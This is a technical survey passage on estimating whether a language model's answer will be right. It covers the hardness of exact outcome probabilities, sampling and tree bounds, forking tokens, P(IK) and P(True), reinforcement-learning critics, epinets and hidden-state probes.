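$$Z = \frac{\text{number of assignments that make the formula true}}{2^m}$$

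For the formula "$v_1$ or $v_2$", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so $Z = 0.75$. Each next-token probability is easy to compute because checking one assignment is easy. But a method that computed $Z$ exactly for every such model could also count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

The theorem treats the model as part of the input, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for one particular network. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, partly close this gap. They study the probability that a model leaks a secret, but define a leak as any output that an efficient program recognises, so the result could also cover correct answers that such a program can recognise. They construct a fixed transformer that samples from its most probable tokens. The prompt describes a logical circuit, and the probability of a chosen output equals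 the fraction of random inputs for which the circuit returns 1. The difficulty can therefore come entirely from the prompt. For general models, they also show that even deciding whether the probability exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5, is as hard as deciding whether most random runs of an arbitrary efficient program succeed.

Their transformer is an idealised one designed to simulate circuits, and nobody has shown that trained models behave this way on ordinary questions. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show how far theory and practice can differ in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*. A tokenizer splits a string in one standard way, but many other splits spell the same string. The abstract of their paper has more than $10^{267}$ of them under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. Geh and colleagues prove that adding up the probabilities of all the splits is #P-hard, assuming that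 language models can express any set of next-token probabilities. They then estimate the sum for real models and find that it is usually almost the same as the probability of the standard split. One exception is the rare word "Hypnopaturist", for which a nonstandard split has 99.5% of the probability and the standard one has 0.04%.

These theorems concern exact values. Whether approximation is also hard depends on the kind of error one accepts. In Pachet and Roy's construction, $Z$ is zero exactly when no assignment works, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would show whether a solution exists, and deciding that is known to be hard. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) probably refers to this kind of error when it describes such probabilities as often provably hard even to approximate. An estimate within 0.05 of the truth is much easier, because random sampling provides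 one. Feng and Stiller note that sampling is enough when the probability is guaranteed to differ from the cutoff by a reasonable margin. The two kinds of error differ most for rare events. If one assignment in $2^{100}$ works, sampling will give an estimate of zero, which is very close in absolute terms but misses the solution. For a question that a model gets right 66% of the time, an estimate within a fixed margin is usually good enough.

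One can also replace the language model with a simpler model for which the sum is easy to compute. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) trains a hidden Markov model, which summarises the past in a limited number of states, to imitate the language model's continuations. The exact probability that the simpler model's text will end within $k$ tokens or contain a given keyword can then be computed. How accurate this probability is for the original model depends on how well the simpler model imitates it.

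### Learning the value from finished answers

The value is hard to compute but easy to collect training data for. If one samples a continuation from $x$ and marks the answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the mark equals $V(x)$ on average. Suppose a predictor gives the number $q$ at the start of the small tree. Its expected squared error is

$$0.66(1-q)^2 + 0.34q^2$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.66$. Training on the marks thus pushes the prediction towards the true value, although no single mark is ever 0.66. One finished response also provides a training example at each of its tokens, because it is a sampled continuation of every one of its own beginnings.

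The recursion provides a second kind of training target, because the prediction at $x$ should equal the weighted average of the predictions one token later. A program can check this without finishing the response. A value estimator, a small component attached to the model, can learn from either target. It can also generalise from similar prefixes to give sensible estimates for prefixes that were not in its training data.

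But no such predictor can be exact for every prompt. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, by Lin, Jaech and colleagues, shows that a model with a polynomial amount of computation per symbol cannot represent distributions whose next-symbol probabilities are hard to compute. More training data and computation don't help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The same reasoning applies to a confidence signal that a network updates at each token, because a signal that was exact in every case would solve the counting problems above. The signal can still be accurate on average for the kinds of prompts it was trained on.

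### Expanding the likeliest branches

A program can also build part of the tree explicitly. It starts from the prompt and repeatedly expands the unfinished branch with the highest probability. When it stops, some probability belongs to finished right answers, some to finished wrong answers, and the rest, $U$, to unfinished branches. If the right answers found so far add up to $r$, then

$$r \le V(x) \le r + U$$

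If the program has finished everything below A in the small tree and nothing below B, $r$ is 0.30 and $U$ is 0.40. So the value lies between 0.30 and 0.70, and the true value, 0.66, is near the top. The bound is certain, unlike a sampling error. If the program saves the logits, it can also recompute the bound for another temperature without running the network again. Boyd and colleagues use a related search that, at each step, keeps the smallest set of partial sequences covering a chosen share of the probability. The total it finds is a lower bound on the true probability.

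The width of the bound depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token in nats, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same entropy. At the start of a response, it could be as high as 12 for a base model and as low as 1.2 after instruction tuning and similar training. Over 20 tokens at these values, the base model would have about $4 \times 10^{21}$ effective sequences and the tuned model about 38. A tree can therefore cover a short answer from a tuned model quite well, but a 200-token derivation with the same branching factor would still have about $7 \times 10^{15}$ effective sequences.

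These figures are rough, partly because the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, according to Yang and colleagues. They may have missed the rise that Cao and colleagues reported because they cut off the least likely tokens, which has much the same effect as a low temperature.

### The price of sampling

Sampling avoids building the tree. One draws $n$ continuations and takes the fraction that end in a right answer as the estimate of $V$. Its standard error is

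$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

For $V = 0.66$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.047, regardless of vocabulary size or response length. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand responses will be absent from 100 samples about 90% of the time.

This gives the value at only one position. Updating the signal at every token of a 500-token response takes 500 such estimates, or 50,000 continuations. The continuations average about 250 tokens, since those sampled near the end are short, so the total is 12.5 million tokens, 25,000 times the length of the response. The estimates at neighbouring positions would still be too noisy to show small changes. The difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.067, so a change of less than about 0.13 from one token to the next would be hard to distinguish from chance.

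Some questions allow more efficient sampling. Boyd and colleagues restrict each step to the tokens that the question allows, then reweight the samples to correct for the restriction. For example, to estimate when a sentence by GPT-2 will end, they prevent it from ending before the step being considered, so no samples are wasted. This reduced the variance sixfold for the same amount of computation. But the method works only when the event can be defined by which tokens are allowed at each position, and whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer can't be defined that way.

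### Tracing attention back from the answer

Li and colleagues avoid sampling new responses by varying only the few tokens of an existing response that seem to matter most. To find them, their method uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. It starts from the answer tokens, finds the reasoning tokens with the highest weights, and repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones. It uses only the most sharply focused sets of weights. It also discounts very recent tokens and ignores the first token of the prompt, because these attract attention regardless of their content.

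The method then keeps at most ten tokens, those whose output vectors are most similar to the answer's. It replaces one token at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01 and leaves the others as they were. This produces a set $S$ of about seven versions on average, including the original, and the confidence is the sum over this set:

$$\tilde P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in S} p(a, s \mid x)$$

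The network can evaluate all the versions in parallel. Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and reasoning problems with nine open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and reported better calibration than other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

Seven versions are a tiny part of the full sum, and all are close to the response the model happened to write. A different token early on might lead the model to a different method of solving the problem, but this procedure never generates the text that would follow. High attention is also only a rough sign that a token influenced the answer. It is best to treat the result as a score that may correlate with the probability of the answer. It lacks the error bound that the partial tree provides and the standard error that sampling provides.

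### Grouping answers by meaning

The sum also requires a rule for deciding which continuations give the same answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but not for free text. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g), \qquad P(g) = \sum_{y \in g} p(y \mid x)$$

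Suppose five equally weighted samples are "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". Treated as separate strings, they have an entropy of 2.32 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives two groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an entropy of 0.97 bits. This removes the variation in wording that makes raw token entropy hard to interpret.

Computing semantic entropy still takes several runs of the model, and Li and colleagues point out that it also needs a second model to group the answers. The second model can put two different answers in one group or split one answer between two. Small samples also tend to give an entropy that is too low because they miss rare answers. Yang and colleagues warn of the same bias in simple estimates of token entropy. Semantic entropy is also zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

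### How often one token changes the answer

Most of these methods give one figure for a whole response. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the outcome distribution at every token to find out whether a single token can change the outcome of a response. They call such a token a forking token.

They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and first had it write a response with greedy decoding. At each position $t$ they took up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. They put each of these tokens in turn at that position and sampled 30 continuations from it. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. This gives an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each candidate token $w$, and the distribution for the position is their weighted average:

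$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

This is the recursion from the small tree, with an estimate from 30 samples in place of each child's true value. According to the paper, each sampled continuation is also weighted by its own probability. That looks like a mistake, because likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample. Weighting them again would favour short and predictable continuations and make the estimates noisier than one would expect from 30 samples.

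To find sudden shifts, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far $o_t$ had moved from the distribution at the start of the response:

$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2$$

They then fitted a change-point model, which divides the series $y_t$ into segments, fits a separate straight line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where they fall. They counted a response as having a break only if the odds in favor of one were at least 9 to 1. Because $y_t$ measures only the distance from the starting probabilities, it can miss some changes. If three answers start out equally likely, putting all the probability on the first is as far from the start as putting it all on the second, so a switch between them would not show up in $y_t$.

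The change-point analysis covers only the path the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also analyzed the tokens it could have chosen instead. At each position, they added up the probability of all the tokens that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. With two answers, that means a shift from 50% to at least 92%. From these totals they calculated a survival rate, the chance of generating the whole response without drawing such a token. The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this description, so the survival rates should be read with some caution.

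Both analyses covered seven tasks, with about 30 questions each:

| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve word problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
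| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The average over the tasks is 29%. In one HotpotQA response, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens, with a probability of roughly 40%. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and almost all the probability moved to her. By the end, the probability of the answer token and the model's stated confidence were both close to 100% for the wrong actress. In a GSM8k problem, the correct answer, 21, was the most likely outcome at the start but disappeared partway through. The shift came at an opening parenthesis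 before some information that the answer didn't require.

If a response's value starts at 0.66 and ends at 1 or 0, it has to change along the way, either gradually or all at once. Many of the change points in LastLetter mark the place where the model, uncertain until then, writes its final answer, so the 63% is less remarkable than it looks. The HotpotQA and GSM8k results are more interesting because most of their change points fall in the middle of the reasoning.

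The survival rates are harder to interpret. CoinFlip has no change points, yet its average survival rate is only 0.20, and across all responses the two measures were essentially uncorrelated. Part of the reason may be that the survival rate adds up risks along the greedy path. A sampled response would usually leave that path early through some harmless change of wording, and the risks after that would be different. A survival rate of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of new samples would give a different answer.

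Token probability was a poor guide to where the change points were. Its correlation with the chance of a change point was close to zero and slightly positive, so the outcome was no more likely to shift at an improbable token. Many of the clearest change points fell on tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Surprisal feedback would miss these, but the outcome distribution changes at them because it depends on what follows the token.

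The study covers one model that was already old when the paper appeared, and the examples discussed in detail are hand-picked. Repeating it on newer models is expensive. Each response required sampling about a million tokens, which cost roughly two dollars at the time. Fewer samples would lower the cost, and taking 10 to 20 per token gave nearly the same number of change points as taking 30. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden activations might predict the forks directly, which would remove the need for sampling.

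## Training a second component to predict whether the first is right

An alternative to sampling that takes less compute is to train a second component to predict, from a network's hidden activations, whether its answer will be right. This prediction is a second-order signal because it evaluates the answer, while the network's output is a first-order signal because it drives the answer.

### A network that bets on another network's answers

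In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) built small versions of this arrangement to illustrate a theory of consciousness. They argued that a trained network can be sensitive to a distinction but able to use it only for its original task. A second network that takes the first one's hidden units as input can use that information for another purpose.

In their first simulation, a network with 20 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs learned to recognise ten digit shapes. After each digit, the program copied the five hidden activations into a second network, which had to reconstruct all 35 of the first network's inputs, hidden units and outputs. The first network learned faster at the start, but after 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second had the lower error as a share of each network's starting error. The hidden units therefore carried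 usable information about the first network's state well before that network had finished learning.

The second simulation is closer to a confidence signal. The first network had 7 inputs, like the segments of a digit on a digital watch, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed another 100 hidden units in a second network, which had two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. The first network never received these bets. The correct bet was high if the first network had named the digit correctly and low otherwise.

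The first network improved steadily over 200 passes, but the second network's betting got worse for about 40 passes and then better. At the low point its bets were right half the time, which is chance, and the first network was also right half the time. Cleeremans and colleagues say the second network mostly bet low before this point and moved towards high bets afterwards.

A second network that couldn't tell one digit from another would produce nearly the same curve. If the first network is right a fraction $a$ of the time, always betting high succeeds at rate $a$ and always betting low at rate $1-a$. Switching from low to high when $a$ passes 0.5 gives a success rate of $\max(a, 1-a)$, which falls to 0.5 and then rises as $a$ increases. In another condition, the second network learned a million times more slowly, and its betting error rose over the same 40 passes even though its weights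 can hardly have changed. The curves show that the bets followed the first network's overall accuracy. An AUROC at each stage would have shown whether the bets also picked out individual errors.

### P(IK), a second output for language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They added a second output, or head, to base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The head produces one number, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and it is an estimate of the chance that the model will answer a question correctly when sampling at a temperature of 1.

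The labels came from repeated sampling. For each question, the model wrote 30 answers and a program marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training applied the loss only at the last token of the question, before any answer, and adjusted the whole network along with the head. At test time, one pass over the question gives the estimate without sampling.

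P(IK) measures a success rate, which can differ from knowledge in the ordinary sense. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would succeed about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

### Why log loss recovers the success rate

As with squared error, training on the 30 copies with log loss pushes the head towards the true success rate, here two thirds. Let $q$ be the head's probability and let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log loss on one copy is

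$$\ell(q, y) = -y\ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

The head computes $q$ by passing a number $u$ through the sigmoid, and the slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is simply $q - y$. Each right answer therefore pushes $u$ up with a force of $1-q$, and each wrong answer pushes it down with a force of $q$. With 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the forces balance when

$$20(1-q) = 10q, \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

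For a success rate $a$, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(q) = -a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-a}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative below $a$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $q = a$. In the example, the average loss is 0.64 nats at two thirds and 0.84 at an overconfident 0.9. Some loss remains even at the minimum, because the outcome of any one sample is uncertain.

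This argument treats the question as if the head could give it a value of its own. In practice the head computes $q$ from a hidden state $h$, and questions with similar hidden states get similar values. The best it can do is

$$q^*(h) = P_{\text{train}}(\text{right} \mid h)$$

the success rate among training questions that produce that state. A small training set or a poorly fitted head will fall short of this.

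The subscript matters because a head that is calibrated on one set of questions may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a model answers 80% of trivia questions about famous people correctly, but only 30% of a new kind of question that produces the same hidden states. The head will still output 0.8, which was the right value for the trivia. For hidden states that never occurred in training, the loss doesn't constrain the head's output at all.

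### How P(IK) did on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training one version of the 52-billion-parameter model's head on trivia alone and another on four tasks. Neither version's training data included GSM8k, the set of mathematical word problems. For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
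|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (fill in a missing word) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score more than four times that of the head trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8k, but the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there.

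The head does more than recognise familiar types of question, since it also responded to material that it had never seen in training. It gave a P(IK) of 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Partial solutions to GSM8k problems also raised P(IK). Correct ones raised it more, but incorrect ones still raised it somewhat.

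It is less clear how much P(IK) depends on the particular model. Perhaps the head only learns which questions are hard for models in general. To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues took two models, A and B, with 12 billion parameters each and different training text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two got right:

| Model that answered correctly | Number of questions | Mean P(IK) from A's head | Mean P(IK) from B's head |
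|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher values to its own model's successes, but by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Each model was also trained to predict the other's record. Heads built on A and B both predicted A's record with an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, the head built on B reached 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the head built on A. P(IK) thus seems to capture mostly difficulty that a similar model could estimate equally well, along with a smaller part specific to the model itself.

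### P(True), a question about a finished answer

The same paper tested a signal that needs no new head. After proposing an answer, the model receives the question and that answer again, with a request to label the answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Unlike P(IK), which concerns the question before any particular answer exists, P(True) concerns one specific answer.

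Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was badly calibrated, with typical values near 50%. Twenty solved examples mostly improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less with code and GSM8k solutions than on short-answer tasks. Answers written by smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judging model, possibly because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

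Judging an answer has an advantage over measuring how much sampled answers vary when a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 200 answers per question and used the entropy of those answers to predict success. On programming problems, this worked less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from base models of 2022, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that the methods might work less well on models trained with reinforcement learning. Much later work freezes the language model and trains only a probe, which takes less compute and makes it easier to tell what the network already contained. Other work changes the head's starting weights. *ALIEN* (2025), which deals with classifiers, copies the network's trained classification head so that the new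 head begins by computing ordinary entropy. Training on the network's errors then corrects that estimate, while a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. The full method had the best average rank among the variants tested, which included heads with random starting weights.

### Reusing the critic from reinforcement learning

Some language models are already trained with a component that predicts success. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, trains two networks together: an actor that writes the response and a critic that estimates the reward the finished response will receive. Training uses this estimate to determine whether the actor did better or worse than expected. Developers usually discard the critic after training.

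Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, a preprint from July 2026, kept it as a confidence signal. They worked on numerical questions, where an answer can be slightly or badly wrong. If the answer misses the truth by $\xi$, one version of their reward is

$$R = 8\exp\left(-\frac{\xi^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

Training minimizes the squared error between the critic's estimate at each token and the final reward, so the estimate approaches the expected reward given the text so far. This is the value from the recursion over next tokens, with a graded reward in place of right or wrong. Dividing the estimate by 8 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the error were certain to be 7.5 grams of carbohydrate, the confidence would be about 0.75, and if it were certain to be 30 grams, about 0.01.

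That number is not a probability of being right. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the answer is sure to be off by about 11.8 grams, or that it is equally likely to be perfect or wildly wrong. A diabetic choosing an insulin dose might treat those two cases very differently.

The actors and critics both started from Qwen-3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The two tasks were to estimate the carbohydrate in a meal from a description and the price of a household appliance sold on Amazon. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared the critic with four signals from the same actor: the average probability of the answer's tokens, the entropy during writing, and two forms of verbal confidence, one stated with the answer and one given in reply to a second prompt.

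Their measure was AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve. To compute it, one discards predictions starting with the least confident and plots the average error of those that remain, then does the same starting with the largest errors. AUSE is the area between the two curves, and 0 is perfect. Like AUROC, it measures ranking, not calibration. The table shows the critic's AUSE for the version with the reward above, next to that of the best of the four other signals in each case.

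| Test | Critic, 4B | Best other signal, 4B | Critic, 8B | Best other signal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates, English | 3.18 | 5.13 | 2.58 | 4.00 |
| Appliance prices | 2.68 | 8.07 | 2.52 | 8.36 |
| Carbohydrates, five other languages | 6.17 | 10.70 | 5.76 | 9.17 |
| Electronics prices | 4.31 | 13.31 | 3.66 | 10.25 |

The last two rows show results on data unlike the training data. The critic still performed best there, but worse than on the original tasks. AUSE increased partly because the errors were larger on the new data. The 4B actor's average error on meals rose from 11.7 to 24.3 grams.

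A critic trained on a plain right-or-wrong reward did almost as well, with AUSE between 2.86 and 3.70 on the original tasks, so the graded reward explains only a small part of the advantage. Most of it may come from training on the actor's results, which none of the four other signals had as a target. The comparison doesn't include a separately trained probe or a P(IK)-style head, so it can't show that reinforcement learning is the best way to train such a signal.

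The method also has drawbacks. Ordinary supervised training gave smaller errors on both original tasks. With the 8B model, for example, its error on appliance prices was $11.59, compared with $13.57 for this method. The critic is a second full-sized network that has to stay in memory, though it adds only 2.4% to the response time because it reads the finished response in one pass. The design doesn't feed the critic's estimate back to the actor. Dhaliwal and colleagues leave that for future work.

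### The epinet and its random index

All of these predictors estimate how often an answer will be right, but they don't distinguish inherently uncertain outcomes from questions the network could learn to answer with more data. Uncertainty that more data could reduce is called epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes using a second model to predict the error at each input. This gives only an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty, since some of the error may be noise that training can't remove.

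*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between ambiguity and lack of training with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label a probability of 0.5 because people really disagree about the drawing, or because it was trained on too few drawings. Having the network predict two people's labels together separates the cases. The probability that both say "rabbit" is 0.25 if people disagree at random, but 0.5 if everyone would give the same label and the network hasn't learned which.

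Their epinet is a small network that adds this ability to an existing one. It reads features $\phi(x)$ from the large network, usually the last hidden layer, together with a list of random numbers $z$, the epistemic index. Its output adds to the large network's ordinary output $\mu(x)$:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z)$$

The part $\sigma^P$ has fixed random weights, and training adjusts $\sigma^L$. The epinet's training signal doesn't flow back into the features, so it cannot change the large network through them.

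Each value of the index $z$ selects one of many possible sets of predictions, like choosing one member of a large ensemble. The index does not describe the input. Before training, the fixed random part makes the members disagree. Training fits every member to the same labels, so $\sigma^L$ learns to cancel the disagreement on inputs like those in the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, some disagreement should remain, and its size is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

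Suppose half the values of $z$ give "rabbit" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average is 0.5, but the probability of "rabbit" twice is

$$\tfrac12(0.99^2 + 0.01^2) \approx 0.49$$

If every $z$ gives 0.5, the result is 0.25. The program must keep $z$ fixed across the two labels and average afterwards, because averaging first would lose the distinction.

A real ensemble needs a separately trained network for each member. With an epinet, the large network runs once and only the small one runs again for each $z$. The small network in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), for example, takes 768 input features and has two hidden layers of 256 units. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes this arrangement as a way to get an ensemble from one large pretrained model.

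Osband and colleagues attached epinets to frozen image classifiers. Accuracy barely changed, but the combined model predicted several labels at once better than an ensemble of 100 classifiers did, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. They also prove that a network with a low log loss on single predictions can still support decisions no better than random guessing, while a low log loss on several predictions taken together guarantees nearly optimal decisions. This limits the guarantees that follow from the earlier derivation, because P(IK) is trained on one answer at a time.

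The main tests used images and synthetic data. In language, researchers have used epinets mostly to decide which examples to train on next. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a study that prioritized uncertain examples and matched ordinary fine-tuning while using half as much data. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds an epinet to BERT, an early Google language model, for the same purpose. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes comparing small draft models with the large one instead of using an epinet.

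Estimating epistemic uncertainty is still different from predicting correctness. If a language model's training text repeats a mistake often enough, every value of $z$ will lead to the same wrong answer, and the epinet will indicate little uncertainty. A head trained on answers marked right or wrong could learn that the model tends to get such questions wrong.

### Returning activations to the model

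P(IK) heads, critics and epinets can all inform a user or an outside program without affecting what the model writes. In June 2026, a programmer posted an unreviewed write-up of a design that feeds this information back to the model. The programmer worked on it in their spare time and asks readers not to take the numbers on trust. The write-up cites no scholarly paper with the same design but acknowledges that one may exist.

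The design runs a frozen Llama-3.1-8B model twice on each question. During the first run, a program records the hidden state at the question's last token in each of the 32 layers. A small trained encoder compresses each of these vectors from 4,096 numbers to 256 and expands it again, which gives 32 extra tokens, $C$. They stand for layers of the network instead of words. In the second run, each layer $l$ can draw on them through an added attention step:

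$$h_l' = h_l + \tanh(g_l)\,\mathrm{Attention}(h_l, C)$$

The trained number $g_l$ sets how strongly the layer uses the extra tokens. About 188 million parameters are trainable, equal to 2.3% of the model's size.

Before the main training, the encoder learns to predict from each layer's activations whether the model's first answer was right. The author reports that training failed without this step. The added parts then learn to make the frozen model produce a confirmation if the first answer was right, and a correction or a refusal if it was wrong.

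In an ordinary transformer, lower layers can't use what upper layers computed at earlier positions. The second run removes that restriction, but the trained network made little use of this. The values of $\tanh(g_l)$ were only 0.01 to 0.04 in the first six layers and peaked at 0.12 to 0.19 in layer 29 (counting from 0), which could already use the output of most other layers without the second run. The extra tokens also stay fixed while the model writes its answer, so they can't reflect mistakes it makes along the way.

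On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the model refused to answer 63.3% of questions and was right on 89.1% of the rest. According to the write-up, 99.84% of the refusals were justified, meaning that the first answer would have been wrong. If so, the original model was wrong on at least 63.2% of all questions, and its accuracy was at most 36.8%. But the write-up also reports about 40% accuracy for the same model on a harder selection of MMLU questions, where it should do worse. The program that marked the first answers may have counted some correct ones as wrong, which would make the refusals look more justified than they were.

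Self-correction was rare. Twenty-two experiments with the simpler encoder produced no attempts. A version with attention between the extra tokens, on a model with 1 billion parameters, produced four attempts, two of which succeeded. The write-up reports no test in which the second run receives activations from a different question. If the refusals were just as accurate with the wrong activations, the added layers would have learned to recognise hard questions without using the returned signal.

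## What the hidden state shows before the answer is written

Unlike the P(IK) head, which Kadavath and colleagues trained together with the whole network, a probe leaves the network frozen. A program runs the network on many questions, saves the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position, and marks each answer right or wrong. It then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

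predicts the marks, using the same log loss as P(IK). The probe is linear, meaning that it only takes a weighted sum of the activations before applying the sigmoid. For a hidden state with 4,096 activations it has 4,097 trained numbers, which leaves it little room to compute anything itself. If it succeeds, the information was already in the hidden state in a simple form.

Being able to decode information from the hidden state doesn't show that the network uses it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a direction for upcoming entropy that was easy to decode, but pushing along it barely changed the output. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the information is about correctness. Kazei points out that a network must encode a refusal somewhere, because refusing is its own decision, but it need not represent correctness, which also depends on the world. In Kazei's tests, hidden states predicted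 correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

Probing finished answers has another problem, because the wording may reveal whether the answer is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes. Careless grading of the answers also created an apparent signal that persisted on new data. To remove such clues, one experiment described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the network's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the network to follow, the probe scored only 0.58.

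Taking the hidden state before the network writes anything rules out clues in the answer, but clues in the question remain.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states that preceded right answers, averaged those that preceded wrong ones, and took the difference:

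$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose a network had only two activations, which averaged (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), the two averages score 2.5 and −2.5, and a new state of (3, 2) scores 1.1, which points moderately toward a right answer. They call $w$ the in-advance correctness direction. The score is not a probability, so they evaluated it only by AUROC.

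The experiments covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used the hidden state at the last token of each question. Predictions from early layers were poor. They improved with depth until around the middle of the network, then levelled off, and the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end.

The direction came from trivia questions alone. The table shows its AUROC on trivia and on five other datasets, averaged over the six models. It also shows two alternatives. One is a classifier trained on the same trivia results but using only an embedding of the question (a list of numbers from a separate OpenAI model that summarises the text). The other is the confidence the model stated when asked.

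| Test questions | Correctness direction | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8k word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

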